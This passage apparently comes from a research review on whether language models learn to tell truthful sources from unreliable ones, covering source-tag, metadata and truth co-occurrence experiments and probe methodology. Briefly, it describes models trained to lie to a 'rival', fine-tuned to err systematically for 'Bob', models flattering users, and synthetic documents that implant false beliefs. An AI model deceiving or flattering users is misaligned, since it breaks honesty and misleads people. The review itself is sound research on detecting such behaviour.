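| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

The model favours formal and well-spelled text, but birth dates contribute much of the difference. Scores for individual facts also depend on the wording of the test. When the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, the average score for newspapers against novels barely changed, at 64.8%, but the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0% and the score for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. A general preference for newspapers should not vary so much with the fact tested and the wording used. Some of each score probably reflects how closely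 a test sentence resembles particular training sentences.

Another result suggests that ease of learning could explain the model's preference for some styles. When the researchers trained the model on a single style without conflicting facts, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific text and reached higher accuracy. A birth date may be harder to learn from a novel-style biography that mentions it in a sentence about Paris giving birth to someone remarkable. The model would then favor the newspaper version when the two conflict, even if it had learned nothing about either style's reliability.

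The preference for newspapers over social media generalises across models. It grew with size among Pythia models, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters, and two Chinese models given translated text scored 57.2% and 60.1%. But larger models may be better at extracting facts from clear prose, so the trend with size could reflect either trust or ease of learning.

### Gaining trust through agreement

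Li and colleagues hypothesized that models learn which features of a text tend to go with agreement from other texts. To test this, they divided the invented people into two groups. In the evidence group, each person has two biographies with conflicting facts, one from source A and one from source B, plus a support set of neutral biographies that have no source. Some of these neutral biographies repeat A's version and some repeat B's. In the test group, each person has only the two conflicting biographies.

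Suppose the support ratio is 9:1 in favour of A. For each person in the evidence group, ten biographies give A's version and two give B's. A model that recognises the source can predict that a biography from A will contain the facts found in most other texts, and that one from B will not. For people in the test group, each version appears exactly once, so the frequency of those facts can't explain a preference for A.

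The researchers first marked the sources with phrases such as "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, drawing the names for A and B from separate lists. At a ratio of 5:5, the model had no clear preference on the test group. As the ratio became more unequal, the model increasingly favoured the source with more support. This preference grew during training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

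A list of newspaper names is a weak test of grouping, because the model can learn each name's reliability separately. To avoid this, a second test has all biographies cite "Global News", but A's volume numbers are below 1,000 and B's are above it. Each person has only one biography from A, so a given volume number appears about once on average, and the model has to learn a pattern across the numbers. It did, but it could have counted digits instead of comparing sizes, because every whole number below 1,000 has at most three digits.

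The researchers also looked for the groups inside the model by comparing its average activations for biographies from four newspapers, two from each list. Newspapers from the same list lay close together only when the name came before the biography. This resembles the grouping of sources that the persona hypothesis describes. It makes sense that the name has to come first, because these models process text from left to right and can't use a name at the end to predict the biography before it. With only four newspapers, the comparison illustrates the hypothesis rather than tests it.

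Finally, Li and colleagues applied the same design to the styles themselves. Without support sets, the model favoured newspapers over novels, as before. With support split 5:5, this preference disappeared, and with 9:1 in favour of novels, it reversed. This is the best argument against ease of learning as the whole explanation, because the novels' style was the same in every condition. The result shows that agreement can override a preference from pretraining, but it doesn't show that agreement created the preference. Showing that would require pretraining models on corpora in which novels agree with other text more often than newspapers do, which the researchers say was too expensive for them.

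### Agreement is not truth

The two 2024 papers reach similar conclusions but differ on how a source gains trust. Li and colleagues attribute it to other texts repeating the source's facts, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute it to the source's statements helping to predict other text, even text that never repeats them. For example, no question says that xyz is Cleopatra, and the model has to connect Cleopatra with "queen" through what it already knows. This second kind of agreement is harder to produce by copying a claim many times. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process as inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that explains why its statements fit the rest of the data.

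The model doesn't need access to the truth in either case. Li and colleagues chose arbitrarily which of two fictional biographies to support. In the tag experiment, the researchers call a tag reliable when its definitions match the answers in the corpus. If they had filled the corpus with conspiracy theories and questions that presuppose them, the tag that endorsed the theories would have matched the answers more often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this risk, and truth discovery algorithms have the same weakness.

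Both papers also leave the full persona hypothesis untested. The second stage of the tag experiment uses the same six questions about new people, and the biographies always cover the same five facts. Generalizing a source's reliability from one person's birthplace to another's is different from generalizing it to a new subject, such as from vaccines to bridges. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had a second dataset about books, films and other creative works, but they trained separate models on it. Establishing a tag's reliability on people and then testing it on books would have come closer to testing the hypothesis.

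This evidence is limited mainly because most of it comes from fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already seen many sources that differ in reliability, and it may have learned to look for marks that predict agreement. Fine-tuning would then only have to teach it which marks matter. The small model trained on lists of numbers showed the effect without such experience, but only weakly.

### Marks in pretraining

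Later studies, and one from 2024, tagged the text used in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose biographies appeared 100 times each, and the rest was drawn from a pool of people so large that most never appeared. This "junk" reduced how much the models learned about the repeated people by a factor of up to 20. When a special token preceded every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2, because the models learned on their own to prioritize the tagged text. But "useful" here means repeated, and the junk biographies were no less true than the others.

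Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web text. They put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of one trained without the names on 50% more text. Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well. The benefit therefore comes from marking which documents belong together, even when the marker itself has no meaning.

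This experiment is at most a partial test of the persona hypothesis at realistic scale, because grouping documents is only half of what the hypothesis requires. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the corpus better without learning which sources are better, and their results can't separate the two. The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but this could easily be noise, given one training run per method and at most 1,000 questions.

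The website's name also affected answers when the researchers put it in the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, compared with 54.7% without an address. A trivia site contains many short questions with short answers, though, so the gain may come from its format as much as its accuracy. (Models also prefer sources with a reputation for credibility when conflicting claims stand side by side in a prompt, as *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found.)

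In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses sped up pretraining, but scores for educational quality did not. A quality score is the closest thing in these studies to a reliability label, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that models use such labels. Broad topic and format labels didn't help either, whereas Gao and colleagues found that specific topics of two or three words worked about as well as website names. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the website's name alone helps less than the full address, whose later part usually indicates the topic. Some of the benefit of marking a source may therefore come from indicating the text's topic.

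### Credible documents and conflicting memories

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the trust idea on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of sources made no difference to how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened its belief on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. It mattered far more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

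These results contradict the tag experiments less directly than they may seem to. In each of Slocum and colleagues' corpora, all the synthetic documents support the same claim, so a credible source never conflicts with a doubtful one. Thousands of consistent documents may be enough to instill a claim whichever sources they cite. The corpora also contain no record of whether the cited institutions have been right or wrong. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a source's apparent credibility has much influence once a claim is frequent and consistent enough.

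In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) searched models' components for a general mechanism that might choose between sources, using biographies modelled on those of Li and colleagues. They trained four models with one to four billion parameters on 1,000 people with conflicting biographies and 1,000 without. Versions of GPT-2 XL trained with and without the conflicts grew more confident at the same rate through the first 40 of its 48 layers. Over the last eight, the version trained with conflicts became less certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

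Pham and colleagues then searched for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that took part in at least half of the conflicts. Replacing these heads' activations with those from the conflict-free model switched the answer in 52% of the invented cases for the most responsive model, but only 5% for GPT-2 XL. For conflicts about real people and events, the rate was between 3% and 29%. Pham and colleagues conclude that separate circuits probably store the competing facts, and that the circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer.

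This is weak evidence against a truthful persona, because the conflicting biographies carry no mark of their source. Repeating the search on a corpus with Li and colleagues' newspaper names and support sets would be more informative. If the same few attention heads made the model favour the better-supported newspaper for hundreds of different people, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism.

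## Leaving the source unmarked: true statements placed together

Even a passage with no source tag and no distinctive style gives some evidence about who wrote it. If a model already knows some of the facts, it can check whether the first few statements are true and adjust its expectations for the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues built a corpus in which this is the only evidence available. Their starting point is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. (They find some support for it in news articles.)

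### Two facts per example

Each training example consists of four tokens: a subject $x$ and its attribute $y$, then a second subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$. The generator has a fixed table $g$ that gives the correct attribute for each subject. For every example it draws one random bit $T$, which is 1 with probability $\rho$. If $T = 1$, both attributes come from the table. If $T = 0$, the generator picks both at random from the list of all attributes. With a table of capitals, two examples might be:

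```
France  Paris  Japan  Tokyo     (T = 1)
France  Oslo   Japan  Lima      (T = 0)
```

One can think of each example as two statements written by a different source. Some sources are always right and the others answer at random, so the corpus is clustered. Each source appears only once, so the network can't memorise which ones are truthful. It can't tell them apart by wording either, since that is the same for all of them.

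The main experiments use 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$. After "France Oslo Japan", a network that has learned the table but ignores the first fact gives Tokyo a probability of about 99%. A network that fully uses the first fact gives Tokyo about 0.2%, the same as each of the other 511 attributes. After "France Paris Japan", the same network gives Tokyo almost 100%. The dishonest sources here are careless, so a false first fact should only make the network less certain.

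### How much the network gains by tracking truth

The gain comes from predicting the second attribute better. Compare a network that knows the table but not $T$ with one that knows both.

- In a true example, knowing $T$ raises the probability of the correct attribute from about $\rho$ to 1, which lowers the loss by $\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho}$ bits.
- In a false example, it raises the probability of the attribute that appears from $(1-\rho)/|A|$ to $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of attributes. The loss falls by $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ bits.

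True examples occur with probability $\rho$ and false ones with probability $1 - \rho$, so the average saving is

$$\rho \log_2 \frac{1}{\rho} + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho} = H_2(\rho),$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many attributes, because it ignores false examples in which the random draw happens to be correct. With 512 attributes this hardly matters. It also assumes that the network can tell what $T$ is, which it nearly can, since a random first attribute matches the table only once in 512 draws.

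| $\rho$ | Saving per example | False examples in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 64 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\rho = 0.99$, about four fifths of the reduction in loss comes from the rare false examples. In a typical false example, the loss on the second attribute is 15.6 bits if the network does not use the first fact and 9 bits if it uses that fact to infer that the example is false.

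### How one layer can check a fact

To find out how a network might do the checking, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed one with a single layer and a single attention head, which averages the information from all the tokens so far. Training changes only one matrix, $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average. The activations are easy to read because every token has its own input slot, which records that the network has read it, and its own output slot, which raises its probability as the next token.

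After training, the network handles "France Paris Japan" roughly as follows:

1. "France" adds to the output slot for Paris, which is the attribute the network expects. It also subtracts from the input slot for France.
2. "Paris" does the opposite. It adds to the input slot for France and subtracts from the output slot for Paris, so the contributions of the two tokens cancel.
3. "Japan" adds to the output slot for Tokyo.
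4. Normalisation rescales the whole list of activations to a fixed length. Little is left over from the first fact, so Tokyo gets a large share of that length and therefore a high probability.

If the second token is "Oslo", it adds to the input slot for Norway and subtracts from the output slot for Oslo. No entries cancel, so four unwanted ones remain. After normalisation, these take up part of the fixed length, which leaves less for Tokyo and makes the prediction flatter.

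In symbols, write $e$ for an input slot and $u$ for an output slot. The trained matrix has approximately the form

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs and all four coefficients are positive. If $\zeta(x,y)$ is the sum of the two contributions, then for any false attribute $y$

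$$\|\zeta(x,y)\|^2 - \|\zeta(x, g(x))\|^2 = 2(\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \beta_1\beta_2).$$

A true fact therefore always leaves a shorter remainder than a false one. If all four coefficients equal 1, the remainder's squared length is 0 for a true fact and 4 for a false one.

In a network with 20 subjects and all four coefficients set to 2, these formulas give Tokyo a probability of 77% after "France Paris Japan" and 30% after "France Oslo Japan", ignoring the part of $W$ that depends on a token's position. In the second case Paris also gets 30%, because nothing has cancelled the boost from "France". The ideal prediction in that case would be 5% for each of the 20 attributes. So this mechanism makes the network less confident after a falsehood, as it should, but still leaves it far too confident in two of the answers.

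Ravfogel and colleagues prove three results about this network. The first confirms the pattern in the example for any matrix of this form. After a true first fact, the correct second attribute scores higher than every alternative, by a margin of

$$\frac{\min(\beta_1, \beta_2)}{3\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|v\|$ is the length of the activations before normalisation. After a false first fact, the margin is zero, because the second subject's correct attribute ties with the first subject's.

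The second theorem is that, without normalisation, no linear probe at the first attribute can separate all true facts from all false ones. For example, swapping the capitals in the true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo gives two false pairs. Each token contributes the same amount in either arrangement, so the activations for the two true pairs have the same sum as those for the two false pairs. A linear probe therefore cannot score both true pairs above its threshold and both false pairs below it. Normalisation makes separation possible because the activations contain a position marker that initially has the same size in every example. Dividing each activation vector by its length leaves a larger marker when the fact is true, so a probe can distinguish true facts from false ones using that entry alone.

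The third theorem shows that three large training steps are enough to produce the matrix in a version of the network without position markers, apart from errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows. Two of the steps improve the prediction of the first attribute, and one improves the prediction of the second. It makes sense that "France" comes to subtract from its own input slot, because under a fixed total length this leaves more room for Paris.

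False examples contribute almost nothing to these three steps, so in the simplified network the ability to detect a mismatch is a by-product of memorising facts under normalisation. This ability doesn't depend on the saving calculated above, which is a difficulty for the idea that truth co-occurrence causes networks to represent truth.

### Facts first, truth later

The main experiments use a less restricted network. It still has one layer with one attention head, but training now adjusts all its parameters, including those of the attention and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each token). Ravfogel and colleagues trained it for 50,000 batches of 128 examples and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. During training, they fitted linear probes to predict whether an example was true, using equal numbers of true and false examples.

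The network learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the table and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples. It was just as confident in false examples, where the first fact should have lowered its confidence. A linear distinction between true and false examples appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first fact.

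This order is unsurprising because the network can't check a fact it hasn't learned, and the table reduces the loss far more than tracking truth does. At $\rho = 0.99$, learning the table reduces the loss on the second attribute from 9 bits to about 0.17, and tracking truth then reduces it by only another 0.08 bits.

The network can't have reached this result by memorising individual falsehoods. By batch 7,500 it had been trained on at most 7% of the roughly 262,000 possible false pairs of subject and attribute, even counting both facts in each example. It must have learned a general way to compare an attribute with the one it predicts.

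Much of the trained network also matches the simplified account. At the second subject, attention roughly averages the first subject and its attribute. The probe does no better than chance before normalisation but succeeds after it, as the second theorem would suggest. Unlike in the simplified account, the embeddings also contribute. Along their main axis of variation, a subject and its correct attribute lie at opposite points, so averaging them cancels them out.

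By the end of training, the probes distinguished true from false examples much better at the second subject (AUC 0.91) than at the first attribute (AUC 0.57). AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. This difference makes sense, because the comparison doesn't help the network until it has to predict the second attribute. With three layers, four out of five networks made the comparison earlier, at the first attribute, and then copied the result to the second subject.

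The model's capacity also matters. With embeddings of 32 numbers instead of 256, the probes did no better than chance. With 64 numbers, the AUC at the second subject was 0.92 for 512 subjects and 0.75 for 4,096.

Ravfogel and colleagues also varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1. The distinction appeared at every value below 1, including 0.999, where only about one batch in eight contains a false example. It took longer to appear as $\rho$ increased, as one would expect, since the saving shrinks and false examples become rarer. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the timing.

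### When every example is true

At $\rho = 1$, the simplified network still develops a truth direction, meaning a direction in its activations along which true and false examples separate. It becomes less confident after a false example, although its training data contained none. The fully trained network shows no such distinction.

The difference seems to come from attention. The simplified network has to average over all the tokens, so whatever remains of the first fact always affects the next prediction. When attention is trainable and every example is true, the network soon learns to attend only to the second subject. This improves its predictions, because "France" otherwise raises the probability of Paris when the correct answer is Tokyo. But once the network ignores the first fact, it can't react when that fact is false.

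Ravfogel and colleagues show mathematically that true examples push attention in this direction. As they acknowledge, this doesn't explain why the truth direction still appears at $\rho = 0.999$, where nearly all examples are true. The entropy calculation suggests an answer. The first fact doesn't help predict the second at $\rho = 1$, but at 0.999 it still reduces uncertainty about the second by 0.01 bits, which may be enough to keep the network attending to it. If so, co-occurrence leads a network to keep using a comparison that memorisation has already made possible.

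The experiments don't quite establish this, because $\rho = 1$ removes falsehoods altogether. A better control would keep the falsehoods but draw a separate random bit for each of the two facts. The table would be just as easy to learn and the same number of attributes would be false, but the first fact would give no information about whether the second was true. This corpus would serve the same purpose as Joshi and colleagues' crossed corpus. If a truth direction still appeared, co-occurrence wouldn't be necessary for it. In all the reported runs, the two facts are either both from the table or both random.

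Assuming that perfect link also favors the hypothesis. If sources are instead right 90% or 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, one true statement is weaker evidence that the next is true. When half the sources are truthful, tracking truth then saves about 0.32 bits instead of 1 bit.

### Sentences instead of symbols

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple statements about facts such as a person's language or birthplace. They used the 25 most common relations (types of fact) and made a false version of each statement by replacing its attribute, such as the language, with another from the same relation. Because only the attribute changes, the style of a sentence doesn't show whether it is false. They then joined random pairs of statements that were both true or both false, with 99% of the pairs true.

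The networks were closer to ordinary language models, with up to nine layers, each containing two attention heads and a feed-forward block (a further processing step after attention). Each network was trained from scratch on one of five randomly chosen relations.

In every run, the networks memorised the facts quickly, then developed a linear distinction between true and false statements and became less certain after false ones. For the relation "works in", a probe on the last layer separated true from false examples almost perfectly by the end of training. In a one-layer network, the probe's performance rose early, dipped and then rose again. The runs differed mainly in how quickly confidence fell on false examples.

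This is useful evidence that the result doesn't depend on four-token examples or on networks without feed-forward blocks, but it's weaker evidence for the particular mechanism. In the simplified network, each attribute belongs to exactly one subject, so "Paris" can restore exactly what "France" removed. Many people work in the same city, so a city's name can't identify one person. The expected and observed attributes could still cancel in the output slots, but the other half of the cancellation would have to work differently. In Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model trained on web text, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation.

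### Is this an alternative to personas?

Ravfogel and colleagues present their theory as an advance on earlier persona accounts because it doesn't rely on correlations between particular words and truthfulness. This claim is fair for their experiments. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic network could identify the source from its tag, but in these experiments a network has to judge from a source's statements whether it is truthful, which rules out style and memorised source tags as explanations.

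The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is better seen as a precise special case of the persona hypothesis, in which agreement with known facts is the only feature that truthful sources share. Joshi and colleagues include "consistency with certain facts" among the features that such sources might share. A network that infers from one correct capital that the next will probably be correct too is therefore doing what the first part of their hypothesis describes.

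"True" here only means most frequent, so the correct attribute would count as true even if nearly all the examples were false. At $\rho = 0.01$, it would still be about six times as common as any particular wrong attribute, because the errors are spread over the whole list. The network detects a mismatch with the attribute it has learned to predict. If a corpus consistently repeated a popular misconception, the same mechanism would presumably treat the misconception as true and the correction as false.

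A coherent false rule would cause a more basic problem. Suppose half the sources always gave the correct capitals, and the other half always gave the same wrong ones, such as Lyon for France and Osaka for Japan. Tracking the source would still save 1 bit per example. But the two sets of answers would be interchangeable, so Paris should cancel no more of the network's expectation than Lyon does. The length of the remainder would no longer distinguish the groups, and the network would need some other mechanism to choose between them. Ravfogel and colleagues' results therefore can't explain how Joshi and colleagues' network recognised sources that lied consistently.

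Comparing an attribute with the expected one also works only if the network can recall what to expect. This may be relevant to a finding by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In pretrained models of two to nine billion parameters, truth directions were reliable mainly for facts that a model could recall, and became unreliable when it had to compute and store intermediate results.

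The most important gap for the persona hypothesis is that nobody tested transfer between subjects. The symbolic corpus has only one relation, and each CounterFact network was trained on only one. These networks learned that a false statement about one person's workplace makes a false statement about another person's workplace more likely. The persona hypothesis also requires an error about workplaces to reduce confidence in a statement about capitals. Ravfogel and colleagues leave this question to future work. In their tests on Llama 3, false sentences made the model less confident of the correct answer in the next sentence, but these tests also stayed within a single relation.

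Recall would be harder with several relations, since the same person has a workplace, a birthplace and a native language, and the network has to compare the observed attribute with the right one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible solution. In its single-layer transformer, a subject's embedding combines all the subject's attributes, and a small feed-forward block selects the one that matches the relation. That would give the network an expected attribute for each relation, but it doesn't show whether the network would represent mismatches in different relations the same way.

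Evidence from pretrained models is mixed but somewhat encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, worked well on the others but failed almost completely on answers that a model had changed to please the user. They conclude that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. But they didn't control the models' training data, so their results can't show whether the general directions arose because true statements appeared together in training.

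A small extension of the CounterFact experiment could test this directly. One could train a network on pairs of statements about workplaces and pairs of statements about capitals, but never on a pair that mixes the two, so that the truth of a workplace statement never helps to predict a capital during training. If a false workplace statement still made the network less confident about the next capital, the network would have linked the two relations even though the link never helped its predictions in training. If it didn't, one could add mixed pairs for some relations and test whether the effect spreads to combinations that the network has never seen.

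## Testing whether a persona was learned

A model can pass every test on the source-subject pairs it saw in training by memorising which source is right about which subject. Experiments should therefore begin with held-out subjects. If the model's answers on those subjects don't depend on how accurate a source was on other subjects, the model hasn't generalised truthfulness across subjects, regardless of what a probe finds. If they do, probes can test whether the model represents truthful sources similarly across subjects, and interventions on the activations can test whether that representation affects the answers.

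| Explanation | Answers on a held-out subject | Probe tested on new sources and subjects | Pushing activations towards "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful persona | Follow the source's record elsewhere | Identifies truthful sources better than wording alone does | Makes a dishonest source's answers true |
| Frequency or ease of prediction | Same for every source | At chance | No more effect than a random push |
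| Style | Follow the style, whatever the source | No better than wording alone | Probably changes the style along with the answer |
| Memorised pairs | Nothing systematic | At chance | Nothing systematic |

### Answers on held-out subjects

The main measurement is the gap in correct share between sources with good and bad records, which frequency and ease of prediction alone can't produce. (Pair accuracy would be misleading if the errors are scattered.)

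To find out where a gap comes from, the experimenter can shuffle the source tags line by line, which makes them uninformative, and train the model again. If prompts worded like those of the truthful sources still get more true answers, the model has inferred the group from the wording.

Shuffling tags separately within each subject preserves more of the corpus. The experimenter gives all of one source's lines on a subject the tag of another source that covers that subject. Each tag still has a consistent record on each subject, and the facts, frequencies and wording don't change. But the corpus is now crossed, because a tag's record on one subject no longer predicts its record on another. If the persona hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear when averaged over several shuffles. A single shuffle isn't enough, because some sources will resemble each other by chance and the model may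 use those resemblances.

The number of sources matters more than the number of test questions. With one truthful and one dishonest source, a gap in the predicted direction would occur half the time by chance. Asking thousands of questions doesn't help, because whatever the model associates with those two tags affects all the answers. With five sources of each kind, there are 252 ways to choose which five to call truthful. The probability that the truthful five would have the five highest shares of correct answers by chance is therefore 1/252, or about 0.4%. Repeating the training helps rule out a result that was an accident of one run.

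### What the probe is reading

A probe at the end of a statement can detect whether the statement is true, but a model could represent that without distinguishing between sources. A probe placed before the answer to predict whether the source will answer truthfully is more relevant to the persona hypothesis.

The experimenter should train the probe on both truthful and dishonest sources. For a truthful source, the true answer and the source's usual answer are the same, so a probe trained only on such sources could be detecting either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to do this through rewards, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained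 on both kinds of trial reached 1.000, so the first probe's low score didn't mean that the information was gone. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so it may just have found a copy of the input.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result with a similar design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". Middle-layer probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. This suggests that a model can keep the correct answer available while it imitates an unreliable source. But the researchers fine-tuned each model on a single dataset, so the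 result isn't evidence of a persona that spans subjects.

If a new probe is trained for every condition, differences between conditions may also come from the probes. Jayabahu compared two probes on one variant of the game's prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials, the probe trained on that variant had an AUC of 0.080, while the one trained on another prompt had an AUC of 0.986. When comparing prompts within one model, it is therefore worth also testing one fixed probe on every prompt. Models trained on clustered and crossed corpora need separate probes, so the experimenter should train several for each model and check that the difference between the models exceeds the variation between probes for the same model.

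A probe may also have memorised the sources. In activations of 128 numbers, a linear probe can in general divide up to 129 points into two groups in any way, so with a corpus of a few dozen sources it could learn an arbitrary list of truthful ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for memorisation in probes of grammar by giving each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that only the probe itself can learn the labels. The equivalent here is to give each source a random label. If the probe learns those labels as well as the real ones, it should be judged by its accuracy on new sources. For a probe that predicts an answer rather than a group, the matching control is a probe for an unrelated answer, as in the arithmetic corpus.

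### Subtracting what the wording reveals

Suppose an experimenter writes a corpus in English sentences, using templates that accidentally end 80% of truthful sources' lines with a full stop but only 20% of dishonest sources' lines. The experimenter then tests a probe on 2,000 lines from new sources, half of them truthful. A rule based only on punctuation would classify 80% of these lines correctly. The probe classifies 86% correctly, which is 36 points better than chance but only 6 points better than the punctuation rule.

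| | Lines | Punctuation rule correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation suggests the right group | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,560 (97.5%) |
| Punctuation suggests the wrong group | 400 | 0 | 160 (40%) |
| All lines | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,720 (86%) |

The probe beats the punctuation rule by only 6 percentage points. On lines where the punctuation is misleading, the probe is right less than half the time. Punctuation alone would give 0% on those lines, so the probe must also be picking up something else, but it usually follows the punctuation when the two disagree.

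Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting how much of the available room above such a baseline a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. In the example, $U$ is (0.86 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.30. The ceiling would be lower if the probe had to predict whether each answer is true and sources broke their usual rule 10% of the time. Even perfect knowledge of the group would then give a score of only 0.90, and the same probe score and floor would give a $U$ of 0.60.

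Garg applied this method to truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Garg set the floor with a classifier whose only input was short sequences of words and letters. The classifier scored close to chance on most of the datasets, but 97% to 99% on statements comparing two numbers. Presumably it had learned that "larger than" statements beginning with a large number are usually true.

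| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe (13B) | Probe (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes found more than wording. In the last row, the pattern the classifier learned about large first numbers is reversed in the new statements, and the 13B probe fails in almost the same way. Testing on a new subject therefore removes many wording cues, but the experimenter still has to calculate the floor for each pair of subjects.

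Researchers can also design the labels so that a probe can't predict them from an answer's wording alone. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether that word was right. In the balanced data, correct and incorrect answers were each followed equally often by either word. They tested three models with two to three billion parameters, using small nonlinear probes trained on one set of trivia questions. Ordinary probes did better on new questions from that set in two of the models, but the balanced ones did better in five of six tests on other datasets. On one of these datasets, the balanced probe for Gemma-2-2b had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary probe. The two kinds of probe also took their input from different tokens,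 so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Layers, tasks and roles

Probe results also depend on the layer, and searching for the best one inflates the score. Vicidomini (2026) measured this in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, using 45 pairs of true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best layer had an AUC of 0.938. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the whole search, the best layer still averaged 0.588, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

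Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of four Llama and Gemma models on datasets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it almost always ranked false statements containing "not" above true ones, and this improved only in the middle layers. An experimenter who chose the earliest accurate layer would have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth.

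A probe can also fail to transfer because the new task is harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was there in a different form. The prompt matters too, since for simple facts, asking the model whether the statement was correct made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A persona experiment should therefore use subjects of similar difficulty and the same prompt throughout, or a failed transfer will be weak evidence about personas.

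Ying and colleagues ran a test closer to the persona hypothesis. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labelled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements (about 1,200 for most kinds of truth) had an AUC of about 0.55 under this labelling. A probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0, and a probe for what the role requires close to 1, so these probes seem to have tracked neither. A probe trained on the role-play data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements.

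A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction, but the labels are reversed for the dishonest role, so the probe can't simply be detecting literal truth. It may be detecting whether a statement suits the speaker. That would fit the idea that models represent personas, but calling such a direction "truth" would be misleading.

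### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, an experimenter can add the probe's direction to the activations while the model processes a prompt from a dishonest source. The persona hypothesis predicts that the share of correct answers will rise on a held-out subject. In a corpus like the arithmetic one, this would be quite strong evidence, because the correct answer changes from problem to problem, so a fixed direction can't contain it and the model has to supply it. With yes/no questions, adding the direction might only make "yes" more likely.

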